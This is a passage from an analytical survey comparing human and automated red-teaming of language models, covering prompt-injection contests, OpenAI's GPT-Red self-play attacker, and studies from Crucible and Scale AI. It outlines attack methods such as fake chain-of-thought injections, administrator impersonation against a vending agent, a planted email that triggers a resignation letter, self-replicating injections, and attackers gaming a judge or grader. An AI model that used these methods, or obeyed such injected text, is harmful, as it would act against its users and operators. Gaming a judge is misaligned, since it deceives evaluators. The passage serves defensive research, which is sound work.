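Language models used as judges have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve a judge's ratings of the agent's explanations. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the program had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. This raised the ratings but added no meaning to the explanations.

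The judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. A red team that checks its judge on a small sample could easily overestimate how well it agrees with people.

Nasr and colleagues recommend using scores that match real success as closely as possible, and reading the attacks as well as counting them. AgentDojo's check on the agent's actions is harder to fool than a judge's opinion, but it sometimes gave the wrong result during the contest, and human judges had to rule on appeals.

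### The human contest

The contest had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge was an AgentDojo scenario, with or without a defence. Competitors typed an attack into a web page, and the system placed it in something the agent would read. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revised the attack and tried again. The models appeared under false names, and competitors didn't know whether a defence was present.

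A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200, which another competitor could take by finding a shorter one. The top seven competitors won between $250 and $8,000. Nasr and colleagues penalised length to encourage competitors to keep looking for new ideas after their first success.

The competitors beat every challenge, but most of their submissions failed. The appendix gives 30 success rates per submission, covering five defences with six models or model settings each. The rates range from 0.0% to 43.7%, with a median of about 3%. Three of them are 0.0%, and it isn't clear how that fits with a human success in every scenario. Rounding may explain it, or the contest's stricter rule, which also required the agent to complete the user's own task.

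A crowd can nearly always win despite such low success rates if it makes enough attempts. At 0.2%, roughly the rate in some of the GPT-5 Mini settings, 2,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Real submissions aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and repeat what works, but more attempts still make at least one success more likely.

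The rates per submission are a poor measure of the defences. In 17 of the 30 cases, the rate was higher with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. It is more plausible that different people made different numbers of submissions to the two challenges than that the filter made the agent easier to attack. The prize for short attacks also gave competitors a reason to submit many trimmed versions of an attack that already worked, which would raise the rate.

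### What the 69% and the 100% compare

The search and the contest shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), while at least one human competitor succeeded in each of the 29. However, the search and the competitors worked under very different conditions.

| | Search | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per scenario | One run, with no restarts | Many people, though usually fewer than 500 |
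| Attempts | Up to 800 | As many as each person chose to make |
| Feedback | The agent's output, written comments and a score from 1 to 10 | A live view of the agent's reasoning and actions, then pass or fail |
| Knowledge of the defence | Filters' verdicts and confidence scores | None |
| Reward | Based on the critic's score | Prizes, with more points for short attacks |
| Effort and skill | The same procedure every time | Varied between people and between scenarios |

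The most important difference is probably the number of independent starts. Everyone in the contest began with their own ideas, while the search ran once and could get stuck. If it failed only through bad luck, a second run would raise its success rate to about 90% and a third to 97%. Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues also find it plausible that several runs would help a great deal.

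The query counts for the humans and the search are hard to compare, because a scenario counted as a human success if anyone succeeded within the given number of queries. Nasr and colleagues describe the humans as more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries, whereas the search used 800 to reach 69%. But if 300 people each made 50 attempts, that would be 15,000 attempts in total.

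Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The search therefore did about as well as a committed individual and worse than a crowd. This comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The result still shows that the search missed failures people could find, which matters to anyone relying on automated testing alone. Nasr and colleagues conclude that human attackers remain a valuable complement to automated methods, at least for now. In 2026, however, Wallace and colleagues reported a test in which a trained attacker model did much better than people.

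An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), also found that people could defeat defences that had passed automated tests. Human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated attacks had single-digit success rates against the same defences. But the human attackers could send several messages and the automated attacks only one, so the study doesn't separate the effect of human skill from that of the extra turns.

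A large group of human attackers can still fail. Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, invited anyone to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. He reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection.

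Those attackers had much less to work with than the competitors in the contest. They averaged about three emails each, and the assistant had instructions not to reply, so they learned almost nothing from a failure. After about 500 emails, the assistant also noted that it seemed to be part of a security exercise. By comparison, more than 400 people in a later public contest made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 600 each, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The 6,000 failures also don't rule out a low success rate. If attempts were independent, a success rate of one in 2,000 would still produce 6,000 straight failures about 5% of the time.

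### Adaptive testing since 2025

Testing against adaptive attackers has since become common practice. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested its own defence this way. The defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, on the theory that models have learned to follow instructions mainly from text. The team attacked it with reinforcement learning, a search run by a language model, and seven paid experts, who spent 144 hours on it at a cost of about $20,000. Of the experts' 2,894 submissions, 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence.

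The team then tried every successful attack from all three sources on every model, and counted a scenario as broken if any attack worked. On AgentDojo's banking scenarios, the defence cut the success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. By contrast, seven fixed attacks had broken only 1.5% of a wider set of scenarios on Haiku without the defence.

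Few research groups can pay for 144 hours of expert work each time they test a defence. Ma and colleagues raise a related objection, that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* often had a human in the loop, so others cannot reproduce the test or run it at scale. Their own cheaper program raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28%. That is well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached on other models, so a cheap adaptive test can still make a defence look better than it is.

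Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, tested adaptive attacks on newer models with no added defence. The gap between Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was much larger under these attacks than under a fixed one. The fixed attack broke 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% on Haiku. With hundreds of attempts per scenario, their adaptive attacker broke more than 70% on Qwen. On Haiku, none of the four adaptive attackers they tried broke more than six of 97 scenarios (6.2%), compared with four for the fixed attack.

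Haiku 5.5 therefore looks far more robust than the models of 2025, though the scenarios and budgets differ from those in the earlier study. The attacks on it may also have been weaker than possible, since Qwen itself wrote AutoPI's attacks. A search can also miss weaknesses that it could have found. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It withstood only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one family of techniques, which the general attacker could also have used.

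## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against a population of defenders

The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran improved its prompts but left the model that wrote them unchanged. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to update the weights of GPT-Red, the attacker model it announced in July 2026, and trained defender models at the same time. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses it to test its other models and to write attacks for their training.

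### How self-play works

*Self-play* means training an attacker and its defenders against each other at the same time. Wallace and colleagues describe each round as follows.

1. The program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
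3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one final version. The drafts don't count.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the scenario's rules. Those attacks earn nothing.
5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task.
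7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could learn to stop working whenever it read anything unusual. That would defeat every injection but make the model useless.

OpenAI built most of the scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models, including web search, email, calendars and coding. Each scenario specifies which part of the defender's input the attacker may edit and what counts as success. For direct injections, the defender gets rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a message to try to make it break one.

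Attackers can exploit the judge even when the rules are simple. In one example, the defender was told not to use Unicode symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often used tricks like this, which are similar to the toy chatbot's trick of "naming a colour" by listing an orange. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models that OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, describes newer versions of these tests with clearer grading.

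GPT-Red still searches for each attack, but within a session. It can run code and query the defender, and it often gets the defender's actions and the probability of each word. In one session, an attacker wrote a script that tried five wordings of an attack five times each. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once, and the attacker submitted one of the four.

Wallace and colleagues used an attacker model with no self-play training to test whether such refinement beats plain repetition. For the same number of queries, the attacker broke more test cases when it could revise its attacks than when it made independent attempts, especially when the number of queries was large. This is cleaner evidence for the value of feedback than the X-Teaming experiments, because both versions used the same model and the same number of queries.

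Training the attacker's weights lets it apply what it has learned to new scenarios and targets, but takes a lot of computing. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models, so few other organisations could repeat this.

### Why the attacker needs several opponents

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. DeepMind's 2022 attacker similarly used the word "invisible" in most of its questions. If the chatbot that must never name a colour always does so when asked for a story, the attacker can succeed without learning any other attack. Adding a second chatbot that resists story requests but names a colour when translating would force the attacker to find out which weakness each opponent has.

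To check whether an attacker tailors its attacks to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained one against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

Letting the defenders learn also helped. When only the attacker trained, it did well mainly against the defenders it had practised on and was more likely to repeat one strategy. In self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped each time a defender learned to resist its current approach, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so it was not simply forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

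In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: one with fixed weights, one with fixed weights that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust against attacks not used in training.

### OpenAI's earlier attackers

OpenAI had been working on the problem of repetitive attacks since at least 2024. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write many goals, each with its own question for judging success, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. They then trained an attacker to achieve those goals.

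The separate questions allowed training on prompt injections, where no single classifier can recognise every kind of success. But an attacker with varied goals can still use the same few tactics for all of them. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make several attempts in a row, and gave it extra reward when a successful attack differed in style from its earlier ones. GPT-Red's population of defenders also encourages varied attacks, without anyone having to define what makes two attacks different.

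A year later, OpenAI trained an attacker for one product, the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator and get back all the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

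In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users.

### The arena behind the 84% and the 13%

In GPT-Red's best-known result, which OpenAI reported in its announcement, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios came from a replica of a public competition and differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

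Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the original competition. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks in late 2025 with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. (This is the contest that NIST described as having more than 400 people.)

In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Competitors saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. They could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent both carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final message to the user.

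On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, about 16% of attempts triggered the harmful action, but only 8.5% of attempts both triggered it and stayed hidden. On Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, 0.5% of attempts did both.

OpenAI's 13% is hard to match to these results. It is too low to be the share of the competition's scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, since that share was at least 35% for every model (the lowest was Claude Opus 4.5, at 13 of 37 scored scenarios). The original success rate per attempt doesn't match either, because it was no higher than 8.5% for any model. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded, but OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.1 alone.

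The technical paper suggests another explanation. It describes a dataset of scenarios, each with a human-written attack that Wallace and colleagues replaced with one from GPT-Red. The 13% is therefore probably the share of those individual human attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. If so, the comparison is between a typical human attack and one that GPT-Red had refined through repeated queries, and it doesn't show that GPT-Red beats the best attack a crowd can find for each scenario.

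The results for GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, support this reading. When it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, it did about as well as the humans. Its success rate rose considerably once it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to use more queries. Some of GPT-Red's lead over the humans therefore comes from access to the target, and some from training.

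People also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with the other targets, because the organisers added it only for the second of the two main waves. It is unclear whether OpenAI's replica kept the rule about hiding the attack from the user. If it didn't, GPT-Red had an easier task than the competitors.

Even with these reservations, 84% is a high success rate on scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

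### What GPT-Red did to other agents

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an agent called Vendy that talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of 50 cents, get Vendy to order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

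GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, where it could see how the agent used its tools. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. Fabricated data in its message made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

This shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live agent, which most tests in this field don't try to show. But the test involved only one agent, and a real outsider would rarely have such a good copy to practise on. Pretending to be an administrator is also an old trick, so the result may be due as much to Vendy's weak identity checks as to GPT-Red's skill.

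The other, more systematic test had GPT-Red attack a coding agent, based on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, in ten data-theft scenarios that were not in its training. It could move between scenarios and use what it learned in one to attack another. GPT-5.5 had the same task and tools, and each attacker had three runs. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones. Training therefore seems to help most where a capable model without it gets stuck, though the test covered only ten scenarios and one small target model.

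GPT-Red's most discussed discovery is the *fake chain of thought*. The attacker writes text that resembles the target's reasoning, and the target treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026), the GPT-Red team had never seen this class of attack. Wallace and colleagues say that it was new when their attacker found it and that another team discovered it independently.

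GPT-Red may well have reached the idea of faking a chain of thought without help, but human attackers had found it too. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks from the 2025 competition into 27 strategies, and fake chains of thought had the highest success rate, 4.3% of 13,878 uses.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the malicious text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research, from 2024, on worms that spread between AI agents.

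### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to attack. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the paper and the announcement differ). It then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna.

Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier. Fake chains of thought worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that the models' ordinary abilities did not suffer and that they did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

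Indirect injections were still a bigger problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates per attempt that OpenAI added to the system card in August: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries at Sol would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Robustness to GPT-Red and to everyone else

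All of those figures measure how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks from GPT-Red or its earlier versions, which also supplied the training data. A model could do well on them by learning to recognise patterns in one attacker's attacks. Rainbow Teaming had this problem. The retrained Llama 2 resisted nearly all the held-out prompts, but a new search still found many prompts that worked against it.

OpenAI's test is harder than one on held-out prompts, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adapt its attacks within a session. But GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. Training it further against GPT-5.6 and then measuring again would be closer to running a new search. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which implies that it expects such an attacker to find more attacks that work.

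Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how far the robustness extends. They kept the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, along with one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The model had improved against attacks it had not seen, since The Next Web reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks had worked on an older GPT-5 model and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. Its resistance was still far below the 99.95% on direct injections, although these attacks are harder than average because they had already succeeded against other models.

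GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 competition dataset, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. But these attacks were fixed, and some defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also blocked every fixed attack.

The training appears to have helped less with attacks that GPT-Red rarely practised. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and jailbreaks, and that they plan to expand all three. GPT-Red did learn to use an image generator, and in one example made a realistic café receipt with a malicious web address on it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will continue to cover multi-turn and image attacks.

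Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the system card's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker adapts over the course of a conversation. The large gains against injections did not carry over to this related kind of attack. OpenAI calls these results provisional, and they exclude the additional safeguards around its products.

The most useful outside evidence comes from Anthropic, a competitor, whose system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, next to OpenAI's own rates per attempt against GPT-Red.

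| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | GPT-Red, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |

Sol was barely more robust than GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, although GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release in OpenAI's tests. The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Luna resisted GPT-Red slightly better than Sol did, but attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. The two tests disagree even on which model is weakest, which suggests that GPT-Red's success rate is not a good measure of general robustness to indirect injection.

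Self-play training may still have been useful despite the benchmark result, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, and the comparison leaves out whatever those contributed. The benchmark also covers only indirect injections, whereas OpenAI's most impressive numbers are for direct ones. Anthropic had an interest in publishing a result in which its own model came first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, so the attacks may also have been newer than those in OpenAI's replica. But real attackers will use new attacks too, and this evidence suggests that the final round of training helped much more against GPT-Red than against other attackers.

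## Why comparisons of human and automated red teamers disagree

The comparisons in the last two sections have opposite results. In one, people broke all of the scenarios attempted by both them and an evolutionary search, while the search broke 69%. In the other, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people succeeded in 13%. Two further studies also disagree. A study from a company that makes automated testing tools found that automation did better, while one from a company that red teams models with human testers found that people did better.

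### The Crucible study

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems, run by the security company Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a language model to reveal a secret. Users can type into a chat page or send attempts from a program, for which the site supplies sample code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Automated approaches solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, and manual ones 47.6%.

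These rates count one user's whole effort on one challenge. Only about 2% of single attempts succeeded, and 41% of users never solved anything.

Mulla and colleagues had to infer which attempts came from a program. They grouped attempts into sessions, in which one user worked on one challenge without a gap of more than five minutes. They used simple rules for the clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and a session with ten or fewer counted as manual. They labelled another 159 sessions by hand and trained a classifier, which relied mostly on the number of attempts, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o then reviewed the sessions that the classifier had flagged, and a session counted as automated if either model labelled it so. This process classified 868 of the 19,823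 sessions as automated.

If a user ran even one automated session on a challenge, the whole effort counted as automated. More than half of the 347 "automated" efforts were hybrids, in which the user also worked by hand. Hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, while purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time.

In one place the study gives 5.2% as the share of users who automated, and in another as the share of attacks that were automated. The figure fits the share of efforts better than either. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,600 efforts, and 347 automated efforts would be 5.2% of that.

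The result is hard to interpret mainly because users chose whether to automate. Someone who writes a script to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The manual group also includes everyone who typed a few messages and left, because the classification rules count very short sessions as manual. Automated efforts had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges (though only a few people automated on some of these), so the gap isn't explained by automated users choosing easier challenges.

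Automated sessions also contained far more attempts, roughly 70 each compared with 8.0 in a manual session. The figure of 70 comes from subtracting the manual attempts from the total and dividing by the 868 automated sessions. The study reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, but that can't be right, because 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. Being able to keep trying is a real advantage of a program, and in one case a program failed 613 times before it succeeded. But the study doesn't show that a program's individual attempts are any better than a person's.

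Manual solvers were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues report this as 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They suggest that human intuition helps with creative puzzles. That fits poorly with their example of a large manual advantage, which is a challenge they class as systematic exploration. A simpler explanation, which they also give, is that people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in 90 seconds.

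All the authors worked at Dreadnode, which has since built an AI agent that runs red teaming exercises. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes that agent, cites the 69.5% and 47.6% figures as part of its argument for the agent.

*AIRTBench* (2025) tested AI agents on Crucible challenges without a human user. Three models solved a challenge that only 6% of people had solved, each in under 20 minutes. On another challenge, people took an average of 195 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 2.6 minutes. These comparisons exaggerate the models' speed advantage, because hardly anyone spends 195 hours working on a puzzle. The Crucible study measured the time from a user's first attempt to the solution, including nights and days off, and *AIRTBench* appears to measure human times the same way.

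### Human conversations against automated single messages

The Scale AI study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* is best known for reporting success rates above 70% for humans and in the single digits for automated attacks, but the results for individual defences are more mixed. The researchers tested four defences, all built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 240 HarmBench requests.

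| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated results for Cygnet come from its developers' own paper, because the model was closed. Only LAT and Cygnet fit the well-known contrast between human and automated attacks, and LAT fits only when each automated attack is considered individually. On DeRTa, the six automated attacks combined came within 20 percentage points of the human red teamers' success rate.

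Up to three testers worked on each request. Each had 30 minutes and started without seeing the others' work. Most had already tested at least three leading models before their release. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to confirm each success.

The automated attacks included AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR, all with default settings, and each had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. Single-message successes therefore made up only about 6% of all the human tests, which is close to the success rate of the best automated attacks on RR and LAT. Testers who could continue had no reason to stop at one message, so the 6% is not a fair estimate of how people would do with only one. It still suggests that much of the gap between human and automated attacks came from the humans' ability to hold a conversation. Automated attackers that hold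 conversations, such as Crescendo and X-Teaming, now exist, but the study left out Crescendo because its code was not yet available.

The researchers warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior. Their more lasting finding is that automated attacks and human red teamers ranked the defences differently. Cygnet looked safer than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often. A developer who chose between the two based on the automated results would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

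### What differs between the four comparisons

| Comparison | Higher success rate | Date and automated attacker | Human success belongs to | Attempts allowed | Turns | Information | Human incentives | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* | People | 2024; six attacks from 2020 to 2023 | Up to three testers per request | People: 30 minutes each. Programs: default settings | People: many. Programs: one | People: replies only. Some programs: internal values | Professional work | Scale AI, UC Berkeley |
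| Mulla and colleagues | Automation, 69.5% to 47.6% | 2024–25; users' own programs | One user per challenge | Up to each user | Same challenges for both | Same replies for both | Mostly practice, some competitions | Dreadnode |
| Nasr and colleagues | People, 100% to 69% | 2025; search using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anyone in the contest | Search: 800, one run. People: no fixed number | One injection per attempt | Search: filters' scores. People: the agent's actions | $20,000 in prizes, more for short attacks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, HackAPrompt and others |
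| Wallace and colleagues | Automation, 84% to 13% | 2026; GPT-Red, trained from GPT-5.5 | Probably one written attack | Both could test drafts | One injection per attempt | GPT-Red: queries to the target. People: the conversation and the agent's response | $40,000 in prizes, for attacks the user wouldn't notice | Gray Swan (contest), OpenAI (comparison) |

The comparisons disagree partly because automated attackers have improved. The attacks in the 2024 study followed fixed procedures or used weak models, while GPT-Red started from a model that could already match the average human attack without special training. The Crucible study doesn't fit this sequence, since automation came out ahead in data from 2024 and early 2025. But "automation" in that study meant a person using a program, so it compared two groups of people.

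Whether a comparison counts each person's success or the group's can reverse the result, even with the same attackers. Suppose ten people each have a 20% chance of breaking any given scenario, independently of one another, and a program has a 60% chance. The program is three times as successful as any one person, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, so the group beats the program. Nasr and colleagues' headline result counts the group's success, while OpenAI's 13% probably describes single attacks.

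Single attacks from a contest are also a poor guide to what the best human attackers can do. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the contest behind OpenAI's comparison, say that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They built a benchmark from attacks that each worked on at least one of the 13 models. If OpenAI used that benchmark, many of the human attacks were written for a model other than the one tested.

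Human and automated attempts are hard to equalise because their costs differ so much. A program may make hundreds of attempts while a person writes one, and still cost less. An equal limit on queries favours people, who think between attempts, while an equal time limit favours programs. The Scale AI researchers limited people by time and programs by their default number of steps. They note that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result, because human testing was orders of magnitude more expensive.

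The prizes gave people goals that the programs didn't have. Competitors in the 2025 contest lost points for long attacks, and those in Gray Swan's had to hide the attack from the user. Most people on Crucible lost little by giving up. All of this lowers human success rates relative to a program optimized only for success.

In two of the four studies, only the side that the organiser had invested in could adapt. Scale AI's testers changed their approach after every reply, while the published attacks ran with default settings. GPT-Red revised its drafts against the target, while the human attacks were probably fixed texts from an old contest. This need not imply bad faith, since a company naturally knows how to get the most out of its own method, but neither study shows how the two sides would compare at their best. The 2025 contest comes closer because its organisers worked hard on both the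 automated search and the human competition, although it still compared a single run of a program with many people.

### What people do inside automated systems

The two sides also overlap, because automated red teamers rely on human work. People chose AutoDAN's forbidden requests and wrote the prompt it started from. People also wrote Rainbow Teaming's risk categories and attack styles, and the tasks and success checks used to train GPT-Red. For the search in the 2025 contest, a language model drafted the attacker model's instructions and a person edited them.

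In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much red teaming instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along 13 dimensions. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words with detailed categories of harm, and time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

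They then varied only the attacker's instructions. They took five real sets of instructions written for human red teamers and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, used each version to write 100 prompts and refined them with PAIR against five open models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

Instructions that named either a broad area, such as physical harm, or one specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions that named a subcategory. Success rates were also higher when instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on level of detail, which the researchers varied directly. With only five source texts, it is hard to separate the effect of an example from everything else about the text that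 contains it.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that automation "does not remove humans from the loop", and that a success rate can't be interpreted if it is published without the instructions used to produce it. If the wording of a request can change a single program's success rate, as in their experiment, then some of the difference between people and programs in the four comparisons above may come from differences in the instructions they received.

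The Dreadnode agent shows how much of the remaining work has been automated. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes how an operator states a goal in ordinary language and the agent does the rest. It selects from more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as translating it, then writes the code, runs the attacks and reports the results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator supplied 68 goals and ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, a mid-size model from April 2025, in about three hours. The attack success rate was 85%. A full assessment would take days.

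The operator no longer writes attacks or code, but still has to decide what to test and what the results mean. The software rates the severity of each finding by a fixed rule that combines the type of goal with the judge's score. For example, it rates a leaked password with a score of 0.9 or more as "critical", even if the product being tested has no access to passwords. The operator can change the rating. According to Help Net Security, the valuable skill becomes deciding which of several hundred findings are real risks and which are mistakes by the judge.

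Public exercises have needed the same kind of work. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a red teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference where participants looked for behaviour that significantly contradicted the model's own documentation. They had to show that a flaw was statistically likely to recur, and used software to automate the repeated testing. But judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand, because people often disagree about what counts as a harm. CSET also pointed out that such software can't decide which kinds of failure to look for.

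### Attackers that refuse

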